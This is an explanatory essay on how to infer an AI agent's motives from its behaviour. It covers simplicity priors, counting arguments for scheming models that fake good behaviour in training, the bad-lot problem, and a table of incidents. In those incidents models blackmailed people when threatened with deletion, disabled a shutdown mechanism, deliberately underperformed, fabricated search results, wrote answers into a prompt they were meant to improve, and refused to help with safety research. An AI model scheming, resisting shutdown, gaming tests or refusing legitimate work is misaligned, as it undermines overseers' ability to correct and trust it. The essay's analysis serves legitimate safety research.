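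Occam's razor is informative only if people can measure simplicity without already knowing the probabilities. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith imagines a murder in a town where every resident is equally likely to be guilty. "A man did it" has a higher prior than "a man with brown hair and a dog did it", and some people would call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason alone. If "simpler" only means "has a higher prior", simpler hypotheses are more probable by definition, and the razor adds no information about the murder or about a trained network.

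### Function, mechanism and sentence

When people call an explanation of a network simple, they may mean that the network's function (the output it gives for each possible input) is simple. They may also mean that the mechanism that computes this function is simple, or only that the sentence describing it is short.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue about AI alignment, describes networks that compute the same function by different mechanisms. The networks learn to add numbers on a clock face, where 11 plus 7 is 6. One kind places the numbers on a circle and uses trigonometry to count forward from one number by the other. Another, whose architecture makes trigonometry harder, finds the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoints of 2 and 4, of 1 and 5, and of 11 and 7 all lie on the line from 3 to 9, which corresponds to the answer 6. This method fails for numbers directly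 opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. The network therefore learns a second circle that places those numbers close together.

The midpoint mechanism seems more complicated, but some networks learn it anyway. A tendency to learn simple functions couldn't favour either mechanism, since both compute the same function. Both also fit the same short description, "it adds as on a clock face".

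### Measures that disagree

Suppose a network reads a whole number from 1 to 1,000 and answers "yes" if the number is odd. One explanation is that a single component stores a table of all 1,000 answers. Another is that one component converts the last digit into an arbitrary 20-bit code, and a second converts the code into an answer.

| Measure | Stored table | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components | 1 | 2 |
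| Bits needed to write it out in full | 1,000 | 210 |
| Bits in a short program that generates it | 64 | about 210 |

Which explanation is simpler depends on how simplicity is measured. The stored table has fewer components, but the last-digit explanation is shorter when written out, since it needs only ten codes and ten answers. The stored table has the shorter program, because its answers alternate and eight characters of Python (64 bits), `"10"*500`, generate all of them. The last-digit explanation's codes are arbitrary, so they have no pattern that would shorten its program in the same way. No general procedure can always find the shortest program, so 64 bits is only an upper limit.

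Description length depends on the language, so a single new word can change which of two explanations is shorter. In English, "It did not want to be logged" is seven words long and "It put speed first" is four. If the company's engineers had coined the word "logshy" for agents that avoid logs, "It was logshy" would be the shorter explanation, although nothing about the agent would have changed.

An explanation's shortest length also depends on the programming language used to write it. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translating program, so changing languages alters the shortest length by at most a fixed amount. Theorists often ignore this amount, but Carlsmith doubts that this is always safe. If the translating program takes 1,000 bits, changing languages could reverse the order of two explanations whose lengths differ by 150 bits.

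Carlsmith prefers to ask how many of its parameters a network uses to carry out an algorithm. This avoids choosing a language, and parameters are a resource that training has to allocate. But nobody has settled how to count the parameters an algorithm uses, and an investigator can't count them once the weights are gone.

### How strongly networks favour simple functions

Many settings of a network's weights may compute the same function. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that a simple function corresponds to far more settings than a complex one does. The theory they used describes what form this bias takes if it exists, but doesn't prove that it exists, so evidence for that had to come from experiments.

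Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran such experiments on networks that answer yes or no to a string of seven binary digits. There are 128 such strings and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers wrote each function as a list of 128 answers and measured its complexity, K, by how far a compression method could shorten the list. They then drew 100 million random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. For networks with a strong bias, the probability of a function f was roughly

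P(f) ∝ 2^(−K)

A function that is 10 bits more complex than another is about 1,000 times less probable, but there are about 1,000 times as many functions at the higher complexity. The two effects nearly cancel, so before training the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of the other. An investigator may therefore prefer one simple rule to one particular complicated rule, but can't conclude that the network's rule is probably simple.

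The researchers also trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training answers perfectly, and one picked at random would do no better than guessing on the rest. The networks with a strong bias did much better than guessing when the correct function was simple, but poorly when it was very complex. They usually learned a function simpler than the correct one. This causes errors on the unseen inputs, but it helps in explaining what a network learned, because the simpler of two rules that fit every recorded answer is more probably the one the network uses.

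Developers train networks with gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error, rather than by choosing weights at random until a network works. But Mingard and colleagues cite an earlier comparison showing that, to a first approximation, training reaches each function as often as random sampling would among weight settings that fit the data.

The strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on the network's design and initial weights. Each unit in a network applies a fixed curve, called an activation function, to its total input. With a curve called tanh, increasing the spread of the initial weights from 1 to 8 weakened the bias. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that was no longer enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. These networks typically learned functions more complex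 than the correct one, and made many more errors when the correct one was simple. With another common curve, ReLU, the spread of the initial weights made almost no difference.

The researchers found a similar pattern when tanh networks learned to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Larger initial weights and extra layers led to more errors on new images, and larger initial weights also made complex functions more probable before training. So Occam's razor is more reliable for some networks than for others, even among those that fit their training data perfectly. These networks were much smaller than a language model. Mingard and colleagues think a bias towards simplicity is important in models such as GPT-4, but that other biases probably account for much of those models' success.

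### From simple functions to simple motives

These results support preferring simple explanations of what a network computes. They give much less support to preferring simple explanations of its motives, because a short description of a motive can correspond to a very complicated function. "It wants high scores" is short, but a model with this motive must work out what each grader rewards. Its full list of responses might be no easier to compress than that of a model whose motive takes a page to describe.

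Carlsmith gives another reason for doubt. A bias towards simple functions may help networks predict well because patterns in the world tend to be simple. But unless there are objective moral truths, there is no true goal for a model to discover, so a simple goal would not be more accurate than a complicated one. Training might favour simple goals anyway, just as someone who denies that there are moral facts might still like simple moral principles because simple theories work well in other subjects. The experiments on functions don't establish that training does this.

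### Why a model behaves well in training

The best-developed dispute over such priors concerns models that behave well. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins in a game, and it collects them at every opportunity. It may value the coins, as its developers intended, or the reward. Or it may want something else in the long run, such as a world full of paperclips, and collect coins so that training won't change this goal before it can gain power. Carlsmith calls this last kind of model a schemer. If all three kinds would collect the same coins, the training record has a likelihood ratio of 1 for any pair of them.

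Carlsmith gives a counting argument for expecting schemers. To value the coins or the reward, a model needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer could want paperclips, staples, happiness or almost anything else, as long as it cares about the distant future and scheming is a good way to get what it wants. So more of the possible models that earn high reward are schemers, and other things being equal, training should produce one.

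In its strict form, the argument assumes that training is equally likely to select any of these individual models. Carlsmith doesn't accept this. If Bob's neighbourhood has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, he may still eat mostly Mexican food because he prefers it. Training may likewise favour one kind of model over another. Even an enormous majority of schemers might not matter much. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal, and each step of training can halve the number of goals remaining. A hundred extra steps would then be enough to offset that majority, and a large training run may well have more than a million.

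Carlsmith is instead persuaded by an argument he calls hazy. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so he thinks the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training would avoid it. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He gives the number of goals some weight in it but doesn't say how much.

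To see how much the prior matters, suppose 100 goals would all produce perfect behaviour in training. One is the intended goal, one is reward, and 98 are long-term goals that lead to scheming.

| Assumption about the prior | Probability of a schemer |
|---|---|
| Every goal is equally probable | 98% |
| The three kinds of model are equally probable | 33% |
| Each extra bit in a goal's description halves its probability; the intended goal and reward take 3 bits each, and every long-term goal takes 10 | 28% |
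| The same, except that one long-term goal takes 1 bit | 70% |

The strict counting argument treats every goal as equally probable. Carlsmith's hazy version lies somewhere between that and treating each kind of model as equally probable. Weighting goals by simplicity can favour or disfavour long-term goals, depending on how simple the simplest long-term goal is.

### How much a simpler goal would save

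Supporters of a simplicity argument for scheming expect that some long-term goal is very simple. A schemer can have any long-term goal, so training can produce one with the simplest goal available, while a model that values what its developers intended must have that particular goal. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, analysed a simplified case in which all the models understand the world and make plans in the same way and differ only in how complex their goals are.

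Carlsmith estimates how many fewer parameters a schemer would need than an honest model. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters. A schemer would still need the parameters for honesty, because it must represent the concept to imitate an honest model. It could do without only the extra parameters needed to make honesty its goal.

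To estimate how many parameters a simpler goal could save, Carlsmith supposes that the model has about 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become a goal. A 50-bit label can pick out any one of them. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save about 50 of the model's trillion parameters.

Whether saving 50 parameters matters depends on why training would favour simplicity. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters that the model can use to earn more reward, the advantage is negligible. But if training favours simple goals for their own sake, and each extra bit halves a goal's probability, a 50-bit difference would make the simpler goal about 10¹⁵ times as probable. Mingard and colleagues found that probability falls at roughly that rate for whole functions in small networks. Nobody has shown that the same rate applies to the part of a large model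 that specifies a goal, if there is such a part.

A preference that strong would also mean that, if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect coins should end up with that goal, although hydrogen played no part in its training. Carlsmith doubts this. If the goals that matter in training are also simpler for a model to adopt, that favours coins and reward as well as long-term goals. A schemer may also need extra parameters to plan its deception, and extra time to think about it. He suspects that the disadvantage of the extra time outweighs the advantage of a simple goal, but isn't sure that either matters much.

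### Counting goals and counting probability

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that only fits its training data can do anything on new inputs. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 sums has more than 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions do well on other sums, yet networks trained on this task generalise.

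Real networks can compute the bad functions. Researchers have deliberately trained networks to get nearly all their training examples right but do no better than chance on new ones. These networks' weights are often close to those that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, ordinary training passed many such bad solutions and reached a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

Belrose and Pope attribute the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities are equally probable if there is no reason to favour any of them. The rule's result depends on how the possibilities are divided up. It gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6 if the possibilities are the six faces, but it implies that dice often balance on a corner if the possibilities are all the orientations in which a die could come to rest.

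Belrose and Pope also deny that a model has a separate slot into which training puts a goal. On their view, people ascribe goals to a model to summarise its behaviour, so predictions should start with the behaviour in the training data. They think what is known about training is evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when subtle clues suggest that it could get away with misbehaving. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

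In the discussion that followed, Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted settings of a network's weights. Simpler functions correspond to more settings, so counting settings doesn't imply that networks fail to generalise. Another commenter added that the counting argument and the simplicity argument are the same. Suppose every 20-bit program is equally probable. If a goal takes 5 bits to specify, the other 15 bits are free, so 2¹⁵ programs have that goal. If a goal takes 12 bits, only 2⁸ programs have it. The simpler goal is therefore 128 times as probable.

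A critic in the same discussion asked what counting goals contributes once they are weighted by probability. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. The critic also described a game-playing system that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training games was enough to correct this. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the system didn't learn any of them.

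The commenter who had equated counting with simplicity answered that this system was incapable of scheming. A schemer would collect the coin wherever it was, so more varied training wouldn't reveal its goal. The commenter also agreed that counting arguments carry almost no weight if scheming is unlikely for other reasons.

This exchange weakens the counting argument, but it doesn't justify putting the probability of a schemer at 0.1%. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of possible goals doesn't determine how probable a schemer is, as Carlsmith had already said of the strict version. But success on new examples can't distinguish the three kinds of model, because a schemer would also try to do well on them. The low figure therefore depends on Belrose and Pope's claims about training, which they present only briefly. The general form of counting arguments given in *Counting Arguments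 in AI Safety* (2026) includes the condition that nobody has a strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. Much of the disagreement is about whether the known tendencies of training provide such a reason.

### Asking what training would select

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a different approach, the behavioural selection model. They treat a motive as a pattern of thinking that influences the trained model's actions, and ask which patterns lead to actions that cause training to preserve those patterns. The more strongly a pattern's effects favour its preservation, the more likely it is to be present when people use the model.

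*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, lists three kinds of pattern that training could favour equally. Fitness-seekers pursue reward, or influence after training, for its own sake. Schemers pursue influence as a means to some other long-term goal. Kludges are collections of habits that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users or writing code that passes only the tests. If all three behave in the way training favours most, selection gives no reason to expect one over another, and the ranking again depends on the prior.

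The approach is more useful when some motives would have earned more reward in training than others. If scheming takes extra thought and the model has little time to think, schemers may earn slightly less reward. Developers can measure how performance changes with the time allowed for thinking, but nobody knows how to count the possible goals.

The follow-up post warns that the model leaves out the effects of an AI's own reflection, which might be the main influence on its motives. It also predicts that motives will change during use as AI systems gain memory and communicate more with each other. An account of training could therefore be correct and still give a poor prior for an AI system that has long been in use.

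In the archived incident, an investigator with the developer's training records could check which motives the rewards would have encouraged. If fast builds earned reward regardless of what the agent deleted, that would be a reason to raise the prior for zeal. If graders used the logs to penalise the agent, and it could sometimes avoid a penalty by disabling the logs, that would be a reason to raise the prior for evasion. Either finding would be a better basis for the prior than "It put speed first" being shorter than "It did not want to be logged".

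## Whether the true explanation is on the list

The investigator of the archived incident listed confusion, zeal and evasion because those explanations came to mind. Their posteriors of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10 add up to 1 only because the calculation assumed that one of the three is true. If the agent deleted the logging script for a fourth reason, zeal is false even though it has the highest posterior.

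### The best of a bad lot

Bas van Fraassen raised this problem for inference to the best explanation in *Laws and Symmetry*. People can choose only among hypotheses that someone has thought of, so their choice may be "the best of a bad lot". Replying to a critic in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) grant for the sake of argument that the best explanation is generally true. Even then, anyone who infers the best available explanation needs a further premise, because the best explanation of all may not be available.

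In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and finds that some cheese is missing. They consider only an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of these explanations, but it is very improbable, because the flat almost certainly has a mouse.

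Lipton (1993), in *Is the Best Good Enough?*, compares trusting the best available theory with backing Jones to win at the Olympics because he is the fastest miler in Britain. He adds that a ranking isn't enough in practice, because a doctor deciding whether to prescribe a drug with serious side effects needs to know how likely it is to work, not only that it is more likely to work than any other drug.

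But Lipton thought that van Fraassen's argument fails. One of his replies is that nobody needs a complete list, because a theory and its denial cover every possibility. A scientist who can reliably rank those two knows whether the theory is probably true. In the archived incident, for example, either the agent knew that the script was wanted or it didn't.

Dellsén answers that the denial of an explanation usually explains nothing. If the lock is broken and the valuables are missing, "someone broke in" explains both facts, while "nobody broke in" explains neither. A rule that favours the better explanation would therefore favour almost any explanation over its denial. Bayesians can compare an explanation with its denial, but they need to know how probable the transcript would be if the agent didn't know that the script was wanted. That probability is an average over every explanation in which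 the agent didn't know, including those nobody has thought of, so these still affect the comparison.

Lipton's other reply is that scientists judge new theories using background theories they already accept, and false background theories would distort the ranking. If scientists rank theories reliably, most of their background theories must be roughly true. Those theories came from earlier rounds of inventing and ranking, so scientists must be fairly good at thinking of true theories.

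According to Dellsén, this reply relies on two meanings of "reliable". Scientists may reliably rank theories by how well the evidence supports them, but they could do this even with false background theories, because evidence can be misleading. Reliably ranking theories by how close they are to the truth would require true background theories, and scientists can't always rank theories this way. When Alfred Wegener proposed that continents drift, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents, and it didn't favour drift until the 1950s or 1960s.

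Even if Lipton is right about mature sciences, his reply gives little reassurance to someone explaining an agent's behaviour. The background theories in that case are mostly ideas about human motives, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* warns that these ideas may not apply to models.

Jonah Schupbach argued in 2014 that van Fraassen blames a rule of inference for bad inputs, which is like blaming a valid deduction for its false premises. Dellsén points out that the premises in the mouse example are true. The noises did occur, and the prank is the best of the three explanations considered, but the conclusion is still improbable.

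Other philosophers accept the objection and change the rule. Alan Musgrave proposed that the best explanation must also be good enough, but Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, allows the inference only to people with certain justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which people usually have only late in an inquiry. An investigator who has thought of three motives after reading one transcript would probably not qualify. Dellsén would use the best available explanation only as a working hypothesis for guiding further investigation. This is sensible while the model still exists, but less useful when no further investigation is possible.

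### Theories nobody had thought of

In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), Kyle Stanford tried to show from history that the mere possibility of an incomplete list should worry us. Scientists often use eliminative inference, which Konstantinou's *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”* (2022) defines as drawing a conclusion by excluding all its competitors. Before Stanford, the physicist Pierre Duhem had doubted that anyone could be sure no other hypothesis was imaginable.

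As Votsis summarises the book, Stanford holds that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their evidence supported about as well as the accepted ones. His detailed cases come from biology. Charles Darwin, for example, thought that parts of the body shed tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass on the parent's traits. Stanford says Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both developed from the same inherited material. If past scientists missed serious alternatives, today's scientists probably do too.

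Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don’t know can’t hurt you*, defends realism against this argument and considers the appeal to unconceived alternatives a red herring. Realists commonly reply to all such histories that the successful parts of old theories tend to survive in their successors. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, thinks Stanford's version does more than list discarded theories, because it explains why science falls short when it does.

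Research on neural networks includes at least one case of an explanation missing from the list. Two teams disagreed about how small networks combine reorderings of five objects, and a third account then explained what both had found. The list can also omit a whole kind of explanation. Hu and colleagues observe that researchers typically start with a favoured object, such as the single neuron or the circuit, and tend to assume that the behaviour is organised at that level. If the computation is spread over a large population of neurons, a list of single-neuron explanations will not contain the right one, however long it is.

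*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that when the data don't determine the explanation, a larger and more complex set of candidate explanations is more likely to include a spurious one that fits.

### A probability for "something else"

Bayesians can allow for an incomplete list by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which is true if none of the listed explanations is. Suppose the investigator gives it a prior of 0.10 and scales the other three priors down by a tenth, to 0.54 for confusion, 0.315 for zeal and 0.045 for evasion. Writing C for the catch-all, the overall probability of the transcript is

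P(E) = 0.54 × 0.008 + 0.315 × 0.036 + 0.045 × 0.040 + 0.10 × P(E | C)

The first three products add up to about 0.0175. The last one depends on how probable the transcript is if the true explanation is something else, and the result depends heavily on that figure:

| P(E given C) | Confusion | Zeal | Evasion | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23% | 61% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 12% | 30% | 5% | 53% |

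In both rows, zeal is still 2.6 times as probable as confusion and 6.3 times as probable as evasion, because adding the catch-all scales all three priors by the same factor. The catch-all therefore changes how confident we should be in each named explanation, but not their order.

Nobody can calculate P(E | C). The likelihood of an ordinary explanation comes from what the explanation predicts, and "something else" predicts nothing. Its likelihood is an average over all the unlisted explanations H₄, H₅ and so on:

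P(E | C) = P(E | H₄) × P(H₄ | C) + P(E | H₅) × P(H₅ | C) + …

The investigator can't fill in these terms without knowing the missing explanations. P(E | C) could be anything from 0 to 1, and the probability of zeal would fall from 65% to 10% across that range.

If the eight possible combinations of the three facts are equally likely under the catch-all, the transcript has a probability of 1/8, and the catch-all comes out at 42%, ahead of zeal at 38%. This also gives the agent a 50% chance of deleting the script, five times the figure under zeal. If the deletion instead has a probability of 0.05 and the other two facts remain even chances, the catch-all comes out at 7%. Not knowing the missing explanations is no reason to prefer either calculation.

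*G.A. Barnard* (2015), a post on a statistics blog, reprints an exchange on this problem between the statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage. Barnard denied that anyone can list all the possible hypotheses. He said that once we allow for a hypothesis nobody has thought of, we lose the number we divide by to get probabilities, and probability then has no advantage over likelihood. Savage replied that we can always complete the list with "something else", and that in principle a person has probabilities given "something else" just as they do given the other hypotheses.

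Barnard seems right that the likelihood ratios are safer, because the transcript is 4.5 times as likely under zeal as under confusion, whatever else might be true. Savage may be right that people can produce a number for P(E | C) if pressed, but they have little reason to prefer it to one ten times as large.

A small prior doesn't make the catch-all safe to ignore either. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) examines the shortcut of estimating the likelihood of a theory's denial from only its most probable rivals. The shortcut can fail badly when the evidence is improbable under every known explanation. Suppose an unlisted explanation of the archived incident has a prior of only 0.01 but makes the transcript certain. Its posterior is 34%, because the transcript's probability is only 0.04 even under evasion, the listed explanation with the highest likelihood.

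### When every listed explanation is false

Without a catch-all, Bayesian updating can become almost certain of a false hypothesis. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. An investigator considers only a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, and thinks them equally probable. If 100 flips give 60 heads, the likelihood ratio in favour of the fair coin is

(0.5/0.8)⁶⁰ × (0.5/0.2)⁴⁰ ≈ 4,700

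The posterior for the fair coin is now 0.9998, although the coin isn't fair. Another 100 flips with the same share of heads would multiply the odds by 4,700 again.

Over many flips, an ideal code based on the true rate would use about 0.97 bits per flip, one based on the fair coin would use 1 bit, and one based on the 80% coin would use 1.12. In cases like this, the posterior settles on the listed hypothesis that gives the shortest description of the data, which here is the fair coin.

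If two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, chance determines which one the evidence favours. Suppose a coin is fair, but the investigator considers only rates of 40% and 60%. After 1,000 flips, there is about a 73% chance that one of these hypotheses has a posterior above 99%. Two investigators who flip the same coin separately could easily each become nearly certain of a different wrong answer.

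A catch-all works well for coins because any unlisted coin must have some rate of heads between 0 and 1. Suppose the investigator of the 60% coin had kept 0.10 of the prior for an unknown rate and treated all rates as equally probable. After 600 heads in 1,000 flips, the odds would have been nearly five million to one in favour of the unknown rate over the fair coin. Motives do not lie along a scale, so nobody can average over the unlisted ones in the same way.

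The archived incident provides too little evidence to make anyone nearly certain that the motive was zeal. A developer who pools hundreds of incidents to compare the same few motives is at greater risk of error, because more data can make them very confident in whichever listed motive fits best, even if none of them is correct.

### Checking the leading explanation

Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, argues that justification for believing an explanation does not depend on comparing it with rivals. Statisticians can assess a hypothesis by itself. In *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013), Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi recommend simulating data from a fitted model and checking whether the real data look similar. If they don't, the researcher should revise the model, no matter how high its posterior probability.

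With this check, the investigator can discover that the 60% coin isn't fair without having thought of the true rate. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads in 100 flips just under 3% of the time, and 600 or more in 1,000 flips about once in seven billion attempts. A simulation likewise revealed the flaw in the winning explanation of when DeepSeek's model would work or shirk.

The archived incident provides too little data for such a check to help much. Nobody would have investigated if the agent hadn't deleted the script, so the incident should be compared only with other runs in which an agent deletes it. On the investigator's figures, 36% of zealous agents in those runs would leave the other files alone and mention the deletion, as this agent did. That is the most common combination for zealous agents, so zeal passes the check. Confusion and evasion also pass at the usual 5% level, because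 combinations no more probable than the one observed make up 36% of such runs by confused agents and 10% of those by evasive agents.

An explanation tailored to the transcript also passes, since it implies exactly what happened. The check can show that an explanation is inadequate, but passing is weak evidence that the true explanation is on the list. Gelman and Shalizi's approach works best when researchers can choose features of the data that the statistical model didn't have to fit, and a transcript with only three facts has few of those.

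### Making room for a new explanation

Suppose a colleague now suggests that the script contained a comment such as "remove before release", and that the agent mistook it for an instruction. This explanation, misreading, differs from confusion because it doesn't require the agent to have thought the script was dead code.

Bayes' rule only updates probabilities already assigned, so it doesn't cover new hypotheses. A common proposal is to take a new hypothesis's prior out of the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed explanations is true. The philosopher John Earman called this "shaving off". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* apply the idea to medicine. When doctors discover a disease, the hypothesis that it causes a patient's symptoms moves from the catch-all to the list.

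If misreading is assigned 0.04 of the catch-all's prior of 0.10, the priors for confusion, zeal and evasion needn't change. An agent that misread the comment would have no reason to delete other files or hide what it did, so suppose the three facts have probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.80 under misreading. Multiplying these gives a likelihood of 0.32. If the transcript has a likelihood of 0.01 under the rest of the catch-all, the posteriors are 41% for misreading, 37% for zeal, 14% for confusion, 6% for evasion and 2% for the catch-all.

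Zeal is still 2.6 times as probable as confusion, but the answer to the developer's main question, whether the agent knew the script was wanted, has changed. Before the colleague spoke, the probability that it knew was at least 71%, the sum for zeal and evasion. It is now about 43%, and the probability that it didn't know is at least 55%, the sum for misreading and confusion.

The calculation also shows that the earlier figure of 0.01 for P(E | C) was a poor guess. Misreading accounted for 40% of the old catch-all, so P(E | C) should have been 0.4 × 0.32 + 0.6 × 0.01, or about 0.13. The investigator couldn't have known this before thinking of misreading.

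Shaving off has its own difficulties. The investigator sets the prior of 0.04 after learning how well misreading fits, so hindsight may inflate it. Asking how often agents take comments for instructions in other tasks would be better. Earman also worried that later hypotheses get less and less probability. If each new explanation gets 40% of what remains, the tenth has a prior of 0.0004, although an idea isn't less plausible just because someone thought of it late. A new idea can also change earlier judgements. If the script did contain such a comment, an agent could more easily have taken it for dead code, so the likelihood of confusion should rise too.

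Abner Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no number. The investigator would report that if one of the three original explanations is true, zeal has a probability of 0.65. This is more honest than leaving out the "if", and it avoids inventing P(E | C). But the developer still wouldn't know how probable zeal is.

### Arguing from a failed search

People sometimes defend a list of explanations by saying that they looked hard for another and found none. *The No Alternatives Argument* (Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger, 2014) proves that failing to find an alternative to a theory can be evidence for that theory. For decades, physicists trusted the Higgs mechanism partly because nobody had found another way to account for the data.

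The proof concerns whether a theory is empirically adequate, meaning consistent with all past and future observations. It uses these assumptions about the number of acceptable alternatives and the difficulty of finding them:

- Once the number of alternatives is known, the failed search says nothing more about whether the theory is adequate.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
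- More alternatives never make a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
- More alternatives never make the theory more likely to be adequate.
- In at least one comparison between numbers that might be correct, having more alternatives makes both a failed search and an adequate theory less likely.

If all of these hold, a failed search for alternatives raises the probability that the theory is adequate. This is true even if there might be infinitely many alternatives, as long as nobody is certain there are.

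Failing to find alternatives to a theory may raise the probability that it is adequate only slightly, because a search can also fail when the problem is hard. Suppose there are equally likely to be no alternatives or several, and the theory has a 90% chance of being adequate if there are none and a 20% chance if there are several. The problem is also equally likely to be easy or hard. If several alternatives exist, a search fails 20% of the time when the problem is easy and 90% of the time when it is hard. A failed search then raises the probability that the theory is adequate from 55% to 65%, and the probability that the problem is hard from 50% to 61%, which is a larger proportional increase.

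Dawid and colleagues recognise this limit and suggest looking at how often similar theories in the same field have made successful predictions, since repeated success would be surprising if there were many good alternatives. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, singles out the assumption that difficulty and the number of alternatives are independent, and proves a more general theorem. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, objects that the proof can't convince empiricists unless they already accept that something besides empirical evidence can confirm a theory.

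The argument only weakly supports a list of an agent's motives. It treats explanations that make the same predictions as a single explanation, so it can never choose between them. It also requires a serious search, and a few people reading a transcript are unlikely to find an unfamiliar motive even if several exist. A good record of explaining similar incidents would help, but the published record is not reassuring.

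### Ten suspicious cases with milder explanations

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases in which a model did something alarming and later work suggested a benign explanation:

| Model | What it did | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Made up search results when researchers inserted false, defamatory content about Anthropic | Took the content for an attack |
| Claude 4.5 models | Refused to help with some safety research | May have suspected a trick to make them break their rules |
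| Claude Mythos Preview | Finished tasks by aggressive methods that users would not endorse | Was too eager to achieve the user's goals |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Blackmailed people when threatened with deletion | A line in the prompt encouraged drastic action |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Misbehaved in tests | Saw them as puzzles or harmless simulations |
| Models solving maths problems | Disabled a mechanism that would shut them down | Were unsure which instruction had priority |
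| Gemini models | Deliberately took the bad action that a test was looking for | Had recognised the test |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Broke a rule to use only one tool, which was faulty | Had no instructions for a faulty tool |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Wrote the answers to its practice questions into a prompt it was meant to improve | Used poor judgement |
| DeepSeek R1 | Did badly on a maths test on purpose | Read documentation as an instruction to do so |

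Claude Opus 4.5 provides an example of how the true explanation can be missing from a list. An observer who sees a model invent search results will probably suspect deception. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 had interpreted the inserted text as a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, and that training had taught it to ignore such attacks. People rarely face anything similar, so someone who imagines what a person would have been thinking is unlikely to consider this motive.

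In the shutdown study, models disabled the mechanism even when told not to, which suggested a wish to survive. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda found that finishing the maths problems conflicted with allowing the shutdown. The models stopped disabling the mechanism when the instructions gave priority to allowing the shutdown.

This is good evidence that confusion contributed, but a model with a weak wish to keep running might also obey a clearer instruction. The edits to o3's test raised the same doubt. In the blackmail case, deleting a line that told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider its ability to keep pursuing its goals reduced blackmail from 86% of runs to 18%, but didn't eliminate it. However, separate work found that sentences about self-preservation in the model's reasoning had a negligible effect on the blackmail rate, which counts against self-preservation as the motive.

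The label "benign" also covers very different explanations. Claude Mythos Preview's eagerness to finish its tasks resembles zeal, which counts as misalignment under the post's definition. A model's belief that a test is a harmless simulation is reassuring only if the belief is true, and Mythos 5's targets were real people.

The post says its list is meant to show that alarming behaviour often has a benign cause, so the list gives no base rate. The ten cases are not a random sample of all investigations, and the list leaves out any in which the original suspicion held up. Members of the team behind *Model Incrimination* ran five of the investigations, and Anthropic ran three on its own models.

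The cases support keeping a substantial prior for the catch-all, and they suggest where missing explanations may come from. In several, the model misjudged what sort of situation it was in. The post also points out that a tool that perfectly answered every yes-or-no question about a model would not tell investigators which questions to ask, so they need the model's written reasoning.

The missing explanation could also be less benign than the listed ones. According to the same post, a capable misaligned model is likely to misbehave when it can plausibly deny bad intent, so investigators may find a benign explanation whether or not it is true. If they added only benign explanations to the list, misalignment would gradually come to look improbable.

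To get a useful base rate, developers would have to write down their candidate explanations at the start of every investigation and later count how often the accepted explanation was missing from the list. If it was missing in 12 of 40 cases, the investigator of the archived incident could raise the catch-all's prior from 0.10 to 0.30. With P(E | C) still at 0.01, its posterior would rise from 5% to 18%. The count would be too low if some of the accepted explanations were false and only the best of those considered.
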